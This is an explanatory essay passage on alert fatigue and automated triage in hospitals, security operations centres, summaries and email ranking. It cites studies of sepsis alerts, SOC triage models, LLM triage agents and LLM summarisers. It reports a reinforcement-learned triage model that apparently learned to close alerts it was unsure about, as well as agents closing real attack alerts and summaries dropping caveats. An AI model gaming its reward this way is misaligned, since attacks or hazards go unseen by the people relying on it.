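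Many genuine alarms were for episodes that needed no treatment. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Other alarms came from poor settings. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

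Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their study shows how many alarms nurses face but not how many real ones they miss as a result. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) comes closer to measuring harm. The commission, which accredits American hospitals, had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In one case the commission describes, alarms sounded for a man's racing heart and falling oxygen, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

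The commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. In 36 of the events, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, and in 25, staff could not hear it everywhere they needed to. Most hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number of deaths is probably much higher than 80, and the count cannot be used as a rate. The commission also gives a larger count of 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010, but ECRI (2013), a patient safety organization, gives 216 reports for the same period. ECRI's figure covers reports from manufacturers, which may explain the gap.

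Hospitals can reduce alarms a great deal without new technology. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a ward at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible alarms by 89%, mainly by changing default settings. Staff silenced warnings that reset themselves and upgraded important heart-rate alarms so that a nurse had to attend to each one. The pilot mainly measured alarm counts and staff opinions of the noise, so it is good evidence that a ward can be made quieter but weak evidence that this makes patients safer. One ward is also too small to show an effect on deaths, since even the five San Francisco units together had only 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month.

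### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect than a stopped heart because no single reading identifies it. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the software missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

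Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so staff had about seven false alerts for each real case. Stays without an alert were only slightly less likely to involve sepsis than stays overall (about 5.4% compared with 6.6%).

Staff could not have fixed this by answering every alert, because most sepsis cases never produced one. Lowering the alert threshold would not have helped much either. The software's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% give a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 3.6 for the imaginary security filter discussed earlier. With a d′ of 0.5, catching 80% of sepsis cases would also trigger alerts for about 63% of patients without sepsis.

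Epic's own tests had given better results. One of the researchers said that the company's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests at other hospitals in which the chance that the software scored a random sepsis patient above a random patient without sepsis ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%.

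In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, and it outperformed the first version at all four. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. In a simulation, muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. The researchers did not measure whether the software saved lives. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

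### What analysts mean by a false positive

Writers on computer security often claim that 99% of alerts are false positives. The number is one analyst's impression, reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The security vendor Vectra AI, in *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, also quotes the researchers' caveat that most of that 99% were "benign triggers".

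A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what it was meant to detect, but the organization has an innocent explanation for it. For example, a scanner may report an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old program needs it. The analysts call an alert a false alarm when there is no security event behind it. This distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a major problem, which surprised academics.

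A more accurate detector would remove false alarms but would still report the old Java version. Someone who knows about the old program has to write an exception to remove that alert. Attackers can exploit outdated software, so the exception could hide a real attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist, as one would expect if nobody gives them an expiry date.

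### How few alerts are attacks

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, along with reports on the attacks that succeeded. They linked only 0.01% of the alerts to a successful attack, while 49% were benign triggers and 27% came from failed attacks. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

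An analyst who opened these alerts at random would expect to read 10,000 before finding one linked to a successful attack. In practice the odds are better, because one attack can set off many alerts. After an intruder took over a database server in November 2021, a single burst of login attempts from that server set off 1,069 alerts. But an analyst who read every network alert would still have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the period. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so a bank's figures would probably differ.

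Surveys are broader but less reliable. Fuchs's figure of two-thirds of teams falling behind comes from the 2025 SANS survey, but the paper's abstract gives no source for the claim that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. In a survey for Splunk, a vendor of monitoring software, 13% of 1,855 IT operations staff and engineers said they deliberately ignored or suppressed alerts (Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* (2026)). People may be reluctant to admit this, so the real share could be higher.

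Managers can increase the temptation to neglect alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close. These analysts benefit from closing a doubtful alert quickly, even when investigating it for longer would be better for their employer.

### The Target breach

In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retail chain, and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector from FireEye some months earlier. The detector raised an alarm about the malware. Target's security operations centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

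People often cite the Target breach as an example of alert fatigue, and the researchers plausibly suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. But Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, the analysts read the warning and misjudged it. To assess whether earlier false alarms influenced that judgment, we would need to know how many the team had received from the new detector. Without that number, the breach is weaker evidence for alert fatigue than people often assume.

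The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Most SOCs avoid automatic action because a mistaken deletion can interrupt business.

### The case for automation

Automatic triage should be compared with what tired analysts manage to read. Few SOCs can have an analyst read every alert carefully, and when nobody opens an alert, the organization has already suppressed it.

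Hiring more people would not close the gap. Using typical false alarm rates and data volumes from 2011, Erbacher calculated that each shift would need about 37,000 analysts to handle the false positives. The supercomputing centre also tended to discover attacks during analysts' working hours, according to conference slides by Yang (2024), so an attack that began at night might go undiscovered until morning.

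Suppose that the alerts people open include a share f of the real attacks, and that they recognize an attack in an opened alert with probability h. Software that reads every alert catches more attacks than they do if its sensitivity is greater than

f × h.

If analysts open 37% of alerts at random and recognize 90% of the attacks among them, they catch 33% of all attacks. Software that caught half would be a large improvement. But analysts don't choose at random. If the alerts they open include 80% of the attacks, they catch 72%, and the software would have to beat that. If a long run of false alarms has reduced their recognition rate to 50%, the software would only have to beat 40%.

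Some automation already works at this scale. From late 2020 onward, the supercomputing centre's automatic blocking system handled about 6 million of 14 million alerts without human approval. AI agents can investigate alerts as well as block addresses. In its developers' own tests, *CORTEX*, a system built partly by employees of a security vendor, took a median of about two and a half minutes per alert. At that speed, 18 copies running around the clock could investigate 10,000 alerts a day.

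The case for automated triage is strongest when software handles only the alerts that analysts would otherwise leave unread. Any real attack it finds is a gain, and analysts would have missed the ones it closes by mistake anyway. However, they have to spend time on its false positives, which leaves less time for the alerts they already open. The argument also depends on managers keeping those analysts. If managers cut the team, the software will be closing alerts that someone would once have read.

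## Triage systems trained to reduce noise

Triage software can read every alert, which few teams of analysts can do, but how it handles them depends on its training. Most developers want to shorten the queue, and the software can do that while closing alerts an analyst should have seen.

### From old alerts to automatic closure

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) explain how they built such a system for Sophos, a company that runs a SOC for other organizations. They started with about 1.2 million alerts from a six-month period and took the correct label for each from analysts' decisions. When Sophos analysts think an alert may be a real threat, they add it to an investigation and notify the customer, as they did with 13% of these alerts. The company immediately labels all the others benign.

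The researchers then described each alert in numbers. Most of these record what analysts recently did with similar alerts, such as the share of the same type that they investigated over the past day, week and month. Others record how long ago the customer last had an alert of that type. A model trained on these numbers estimates how likely analysts are to investigate each new alert. If this score falls below a threshold, the software can close the alert before any analyst sees it, which is called auto-close. Analysts get the remaining alerts in order of priority, and their decisions update the numbers for later alerts.

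In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. If the live alerts resembled the earlier ones, that rate means about 31 wrongly closed alerts a day across all customers. AACT probably missed fewer incidents than that, because an investigation contained more than five alerts on average, and others in the same investigation may have stayed open.

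However, a false negative here is an alert that the software closed but analysts would have investigated, so attacks that both would have closed aren't counted. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, second-line analysts typically detect 85–90% of real threats. Suppose the true figure is 87%, and the software closes everything analysts would close plus 1.36% of the threats they would catch. It then catches 0.87 × 0.9864, or about 86%, of real threats and misses about 14%, roughly ten times the reported rate. The software would be only slightly worse than the analysts it learned from, but the 1.36% is a poor measure of how many attacks get through.

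### What a missed attack should cost

The threshold should depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real problem, C_fp the cost of escalating a harmless alert, and C_fn the cost of closing a real one. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and closing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Escalating is therefore cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which simplifies to

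p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a wasted check costs $5 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $50,000, the miss is 10,000 times as expensive. An analyst should therefore see any alert with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

Triage software rewarded for accuracy treats missing an attack and escalating a false alarm as equally bad, so it escalates an alert only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. It would close an alert that had a 40% chance of being an attack. Rewarding closed tickets sets the same threshold if each correct closure earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. But people rarely discover wrong closures, so in practice the software would lose few points for them and the threshold would be even higher.

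Vendors nevertheless advertise accuracy. The security company Rapid7 (2025) announced an AI triage feature that classifies alerts with 99.93% accuracy. In the imaginary SOC described earlier, closing every alert unread would score higher, at 99.98%. Rapid7's figure would be more impressive if a larger share of its alerts were attacks, which may be the case, but a customer can't tell from the accuracy figure alone.

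A threshold of 0.0001 is less extreme than it sounds. The hypothetical filter for that SOC closes about 50,000 alerts for each attack it misses, so the average closed alert is well below the threshold. Knowing p is harder, because someone would have to review about 10,000 alerts scored at 0.0001 to expect to find even one attack and check that the score is accurate. Staff time is also limited. If a team can read only 100 alerts a day and 500 are above the threshold, it has to pick the 100 most likely to be attacks, and each false alarm it reads takes time in which an analyst might have found a real attack.

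Perhaps for these reasons, cost-based thresholds seem more common in research than in products. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one proposal that combines these thresholds with calibrated confidence scores. The proposal's developers tested it on a public dataset, not in a working SOC.

Medicine offers an example of a score that takes unequal costs into account. In the 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, teams wrote software to identify false alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The organizers scored entries by

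score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN),

where TP is the number of real alarms the software kept, TN the false alarms it silenced, FP the false alarms it kept and FN the real alarms it silenced. Suppose 40 of 100 alarms are real. Software that silenced all of them would be 60% accurate, while software that kept them all would be 40% accurate. The challenge score reverses this order, giving 23 to the software that silences everything and 40 to the one that keeps everything.

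If a missed alarm counts five times as much as a false one, the best threshold is roughly a one-in-six chance that the alarm is real. The weight of five is a judgment, and one could argue for a much larger one when the patient's heart may have stopped. The organizers stated the weight openly, so anyone could dispute it. Accuracy also implies a weighting, because it counts missed and false alarms equally, but few people who use it would defend that choice.

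### Closures that train the next version

The labels can also get worse over time. If the organization records the software's unchecked closures as benign, the next version will learn from those guesses as if an analyst had confirmed them.

Suppose one type of alert comes in 1,000 times a month, and 20 of those alerts are real attacks every month. In the first month, analysts read all 1,000 and recognize 18 of the attacks. Software trained on that month's records puts the chance of an attack at 1.8%. It is set to close any alert with a chance below 50%, so it closes all 1,000 in the second month, and the records for that month show no attacks. Software retrained on both months puts the chance at 0.9% (18 in 2,000). The managers then realize that the threshold was far too high and lower it to 1%. The software still closes all of these alerts, although it would have escalated them all at that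 threshold before it was retrained.

This resembles normalization of deviance, except that nobody has to look at the evidence and accept it.

Turcotte and colleagues describe updating AACT from analysts' decisions, which should stop it from learning from its own closures. But it then gets no new evidence about the types of alert it always closes. When there are no recent decisions for a type, AACT sets the share of alerts investigated to zero, just as it would if analysts had closed them all. Its other features, such as the number of alerts still unresolved, may help distinguish the two cases.

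People who tune rules by hand cause a similar drift. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traces nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given attack technique. People add exceptions when a rule gets noisy, but removing them is nobody's job and requires knowing why they were added. Many of these exceptions may still be right, such as one that stopped a rule from firing at every upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus software.

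The software company Elastic has described the triage agents that its own security team uses. When an alert comes in, one agent reads how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the previous 30 days. Elastic instructs this agent to treat the analysts' closure reasons as the truth. A second agent reads the result, follows the rule's written investigation guide, runs searches and reaches a verdict. A third writes the summary that analysts see.

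Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after the team added this history and other context. The company counts a verdict as correct when it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. Where most alerts are harmless, an agent could therefore agree with analysts most of the time by calling nearly everything harmless. The improvement was still useful to the analysts, who had stopped reading the earlier summaries because so many were wrong.

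The team later added a one-click button that accepts the agent's verdict, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. The button came after the rise to 92%, so it probably didn't cause it. But if a hurried analyst clicks it without checking, the click records the agent's verdict as correct, and the agents will treat that record as true for the next 30 days. Elastic lets analysts mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, which helps if they look closely enough to notice the error.

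### Language models as triage analysts

Instead of learning only from past closures, a large language model can read an alert and reason about it, somewhat as an analyst would. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation contained 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them. In one two-day run, ordinary detection software raised alerts for 39 of 73 attacks, and a language model then decided which alerts analysts would see. The main results were:

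| Setup | False alerts reaching analysts per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite, allowed to close only lower-risk alerts with high confidence | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, a larger model | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
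| Gemini 4 with tools for searching the logs | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without restrictions or tools, the models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Another alert may still reveal the same attack, but analysts would never have heard about 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks.

Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 spared analysts about 44 false alerts but missed 12 attacks. That trade is worthwhile only if missing an attack does less harm than four wasted checks. Attacks were far more common in the simulation than in a real network, where the same model would remove many more false alerts for each attack it missed. But analysts could probably have read 33 false alerts a day without help.

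Canale also trained a small model, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers. Part of the reward was one point for closing a harmless alert, minus one for closing an attack, half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p on average and sending it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Even with the penalty for missed attacks, this threshold was 4,000 times higher than the 0.0001 in the earlier example.

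In one run, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% on attack types the model had seen in training. But on types that Canale held back from training, wrongful closures rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale suspects that the model learned to close whatever it was unsure about, and it would be least sure about unfamiliar types of attack. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger helped in one run but not in another.

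Tsegai and colleagues compared five common AI agent designs in ALERT-BENCH, a test in which agents must search the logs for evidence themselves. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each design the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All five designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

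Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. The simplest design that used repeated searches closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, and none of the designs checked for that.

Asking an agent to review its own work led to more wrong decisions. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The design that used the least computing did best.

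Other tests have been more favourable. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed 14 of 475 real threats, but it escalated 27% of the harmless alerts. A SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day would get about 2,660 false alarms at that rate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results from a triage agent, but its test used only six invented alerts.

Researchers sometimes report mainly on how well a system reduces noise. *CORTEX*, which divides the work among several agents, had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent. The paper lists recall, or sensitivity, among its measures but reports it only as part of a combined score, so readers can't see how many real threats the system closed.

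### How far better context, tuning and abstention help

Developers may reply that these failures come from early designs, and that agents will improve with better context, more careful tuning and an option to mark cases as uncertain. Good evidence supports some of these claims.

Context affects how well automated triage keeps real attacks. *CT0* (2026) describes a language model that ranked groups of alerts using little more than the rule name and a rough count. When the researchers let a quarter of the groups through, the model kept only 6% of those linked to attacks. Picking a quarter at random would have kept about 25%, and ranking groups by number of alerts kept 42.4%. In one of Canale's simulations, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it followed a simple detection system and 67% when it followed one that connected related alerts, with the same number of false alarms.

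A better design can also help. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same 1,247 alerts, the system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless ones. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

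This result is less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web server errors, and those rules produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a language model by escalating everything from the two rules. The system missed all three alerts from one rare type of activity and one of two from another, though it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with different attacks. The result also depends on the underlying model, since the same design caught only 9% of attack alerts in a smaller test with a small model from Meta.

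Careful tuning might include limiting what the model may decide. In Canale's preferred setup, a fixed policy sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close others only when its stated confidence is at least 90%. Over three simulated periods, false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model missed none of the attacks left to its judgment. On three new periods, it missed four. The whole setup, including the detection rules, found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. Most of that gap arose before any alerts reached the language model, so better triage alone could not close it.

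The third remedy is abstention, where the software can leave an alert undecided. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes an agent that can call an alert malicious, benign or "uncertain", or ask for another round of investigation. This is better than forcing a guess, but someone then has to read the uncertain alerts. Leaving them unread is the same as closing them, while having analysts read them is the same as escalating at a lower threshold and takes as much analyst time.

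Abstention also depends on the software reporting lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Canale's small models reported 90% confidence in every answer because their training examples all used that number. A rule that let them close alerts at 90% confidence or more therefore let them close any alert.

Older methods can also do well without a language model. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a filter, already in use by customers, that groups alerts by the similarity of the commands that triggered them. The paper reports that it removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. These are the developers' own figures, but if they hold elsewhere, they are far better than any in Canale's table.

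The reply is probably right that developers can prevent many of the mistakes found in these tests. But testing for missed attacks requires correct labels for the alerts, which a working security operations center doesn't have. Better context doesn't solve this if it comes from past closures, because an attack that analysts closed by mistake becomes a reason to close the next one.

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, which describes the triage product the company sells, gives sensible advice on closing alerts automatically. Auto-close is off by default, and Elastic recommends comparing the software's verdicts with analysts' decisions before turning auto-close on, one rule at a time. It also tells customers to watch for missed threats more closely than they watch the length of the queue. To do that, someone has to reread some of the closed alerts, which uses up part of the time the software saved.

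## Summaries and rankings that drop the caveat

A team can still lose a warning with auto-close switched off. The summary of the analysts' findings that goes to a manager may leave the warning out, or the full warning may be so far down her inbox that she never reads it. In both cases the records show an open item that reached the right person.

James March and Herbert Simon described the first problem in *Organizations* (1958), long before software wrote summaries. They called it "uncertainty absorption," in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. A surveyor who writes "foundations sound" leaves out his doubts about the two corners where he couldn't dig. Every organization needs this, because a director who wanted the evidence for everything would have to do everybody's job. But the reader can no longer tell a firm conclusion from a shaky one. The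 slide about *Columbia*'s foam strike at least included the awkward number in its last lines, and a shorter summary would probably have cut it.

### Six screens

In a hierarchy, the same thing happens at every level. Tullock, in *Bureaucracy*, a volume that includes his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, and Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, are the usual sources for a simple calculation of the effect. If a report passes through six officials and each passes on half of what he receives, the share that reaches the top is

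(1/2)⁶ = 1/64,

or about 1.6%.

Whether the warning is in the sixty-fourth of the report that gets through depends on how the six officials choose what to cut. If they all think it is the most important line, it survives every cut. If they cut at random, it has a 1 in 64 chance. If they all regard caveats as padding, the first official removes it. Software could easily produce this last case, because a company may use the same model to write the summaries at every level.

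Even a caveat that each official keeps 90% of the time reaches the top only 53% of the time.

### An engineer's warning after two summaries

Suppose an engineer at a water plant writes to her team: "Pump 4 ran for six hours at 80% load on Tuesday without overheating. We haven't tested it above that, and I wouldn't run it at full load until the backup cooling line is back."

An AI agent writes the team's daily digest: "Pump 4 ran at 80% load without overheating. Backup cooling line awaiting repair." A second agent condenses several digests for the plant manager and leaves out the load: "Pump 4 runs without overheating. Cooling repair pending." The following week the manager needs more water and orders full load, although the original result was only for 80%.

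The first summary caused most of the harm, although the second looks worse. The first kept both facts but dropped the word "until", which connected them, so the repair looked like a separate item and the 80% looked like a detail. The second agent could have restored the condition only by going back to the engineer's message.

The engineer could have made the condition harder to lose by opening with it: "Don't run Pump 4 above 80% load until the backup cooling line is back." The manager could also ask for digests that copy word for word any sentence containing "until", "unless" or "only if", though this would make the digests longer.

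### How language models widen a claim

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models make this kind of change to scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and checked them for three ways of widening a claim: extending a result about particular patients to patients in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

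One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarized the trial's conclusion by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and it called the drug safe although the conclusion did not mention safety.

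For 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion, the newer models gave these results:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

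Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Setting the models' randomness to zero helped considerably.

They also compared some of the models with experts who had summarized the same articles for a medical newsletter. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models, but the difference in frequency is smaller than that. If experts drew broad conclusions in 30% of their summaries, for example, odds five times higher would mean about 68% for the models.

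Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak evidence for Claude 3.7, which scored almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5 but fell on the other side of the cutoff for statistical significance.

Current models may do better than these, which all date from March 2025 or earlier, though the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. A change of tense is a mild fault, and widening a claim doesn't always weaken a warning. For example, "the valve may stick in a hard frost" could become "the valve sticks", which would only cause a false alarm. The risk is greatest when a warning takes the form of a limited reassurance, as the engineer's did, because widening the claim removes the limit.

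### How Outlook and Gmail rank mail

Ranking can bury a warning without changing its wording. Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox* explains how Copilot, the company's AI assistant, rates incoming Outlook messages as high, normal or low priority. Copilot considers the people on the thread, their job titles and the content, and it favors messages that require the user to act. The user must also state at least one priority, and the first example on the page is "It's from my manager". Microsoft has rolled out the feature to 3.7 million email accounts.

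Gmail relies more on the user's habits. Google's *Importance markers in Gmail* lists as signals of importance whom the user emails and how often, which messages the user opens, answers, stars, archives or deletes, and which keywords appear in the mail the user usually reads. In January 2026, Google announced AI Inbox, a page of to-dos and topic summaries. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, AI Inbox identifies "VIPs" using frequent correspondence, the contacts list and relationships it infers from messages.

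Suppose a junior technician emails a director for the first time to report a strange smell near a solvent tank. He would probably score like this:

| Signal | The technician's email |
|---|---|
| How often the director writes to him | Never |
| Whether she opened or answered his earlier mail | There is none |
| Keywords from mail she usually reads | Few, if the problem is new |
| Job title | Probably low, though Microsoft doesn't explain how titles count |
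| Her stated priorities | Low, unless she foresaw this kind of problem |
| A need for action | Low if he only mentions the smell, higher if he asks her to do something |

These signals are sensible for most mail. Suppose 5% of messages from the director's regular correspondents need her attention, compared with 0.5% of those from strangers. Software that ranks messages by this probability puts strangers last. But regular correspondents will usually write again if she doesn't answer. If missing an important message from a stranger does 100 times as much harm as missing one from a regular correspondent, the expected harm of skipping a stranger's message is ten times higher, and strangers should come first.

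The director could add a priority such as "It reports a possible safety problem, whoever sent it". This is free and would probably help, provided the software classifies a smell near a tank as a safety problem.

Some mail gets no rating. Copilot does not evaluate encrypted messages it can't read, messages with very little content, or messages that a rule has sent to a subfolder. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* explains that AI Inbox uses only the "Primary" tab and does not support attachments. Both products may fail to flag a warning from a technician who writes "please see attached" and puts his evidence in a careful report.

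The email still arrives, and Microsoft promises that the rating never delays it. A low rating does harm mainly if the director sorts by priority or shows only high-priority mail. She is unlikely to notice the rating, because Outlook hides the low-priority mark by default. Outlook also replaces the first line of each message in the list with a summary, so an engineer who puts her condition in the first line can't be sure the director will see it in the list.

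AI Inbox links each item to the original email, which is a useful safeguard, but its "Mark all as read" button also marks the underlying emails as read. If a director clicks it after skimming the topic summaries, the emails will appear as opened even if she never saw them.

Agents that merge support tickets can lose a detail. Suppose twelve employees report that a badge reader is slow. A thirteenth reports that it is slow and that it opened the door for a card she had reported stolen. An agent could reasonably merge the thirteen tickets under "badge reader slow", and a technician would then fix the delay and close them all.

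### Urgent messages from patients

Data on missed warnings are better in medicine than in office mail, because doctors can judge which messages were urgent. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing the software's output and found hazards in 165, including pediatric overdoses and worsening drug use.

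The researchers told three language models to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt. GPT-5.5 still missed 112 of the 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 missed 116 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 162. Showing each model eight similar messages with the correct answers raised the misses to 122 for GPT-5.5 and 129 for Claude, and left Gemini's almost unchanged at 161.

A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. GPT-5.5 also flagged 14% of the harmless messages, which gives it a d′ of about 0.6, close to that of Epic's first sepsis model. The decision-support system already in use was no better. At one setting it missed 161 hazards, and at another it caught 154 of them only by flagging 91% of all messages.

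Two arrangements caught at least 80% of the hazards, but clinicians still had to read most of the messages. For every 1,000 messages, the first flagged 729 for review and missed 12 hazards. Clinicians who read 729 messages chosen at random would have missed about 22, so the software helped, but it saved only a modest amount of time. The second sent clinicians any message that at least two of thirteen tools had flagged. It sent them 878 of every 1,000 messages and missed 5 hazards.

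The models judged each message alone, without the patient's history or a chance to ask a question. The patients were also unusual, averaging about four emergency department visits a year. And the medical assistants who normally sort such messages might miss many of the same ones, so the misses don't show that software is worse. But the problem also appeared in a test of a consumer chatbot by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which Basu and colleagues cite. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, and the chatbot underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies among them.

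### Warnings that a busy reader would have skipped

An agent that reads everything might catch some warnings that people overlook. A reviewer for Android Authority (2026) wrote that he used to miss important emails among the promotions and that AI Inbox helped by leaving the promotions out. This is only one person's impression, and separating advertising from other mail is much easier than recognizing a technician's warning. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* proposes that software flag messages about sudden changes in vision for faster review, but notes that these systems still need testing in live use.

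The patient-message study contains better evidence, though its headline results are discouraging. GPT-5.5 flagged 305 of the 2,000 messages, and 53 of those contained hazards. A clinician with time for only 305 messages would have found about 25 hazards by choosing at random, or about twice as many by following the model's flags. A real clinician skims before choosing, so the true advantage is probably smaller. The model is still useful for deciding what to read first, as long as somebody later reads the other 1,695 messages, which contain 112 hazards.

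An agent can also shorten the chain. If it writes a digest directly from the engineer's message, the warning passes through one filter instead of six. An agent that kept only 70% of caveats would then deliver more of them than six successive officials who each kept 90%. That advantage disappears if the agent works from other agents' digests, as the plant manager's agent did.

None of this shows whether managers act on more warnings when they have such an agent. A company could find out by planting realistic warnings from unfamiliar senders in the inboxes of managers with and without the agent, and counting how many each group follows up on.

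## Weak signals that matter only in number: drug-safety and aviation reports

Unlike the technician's email about a strange smell, some warnings are not worth reading by themselves. A doctor who reports that a patient on a new drug had a nosebleed has told the regulator almost nothing, because people also get nosebleeds without the drug. If forty doctors report the same thing about the same drug in a month, the drug may be causing it, though no single report is alarming. Triage that judges each report separately could reasonably close all forty.

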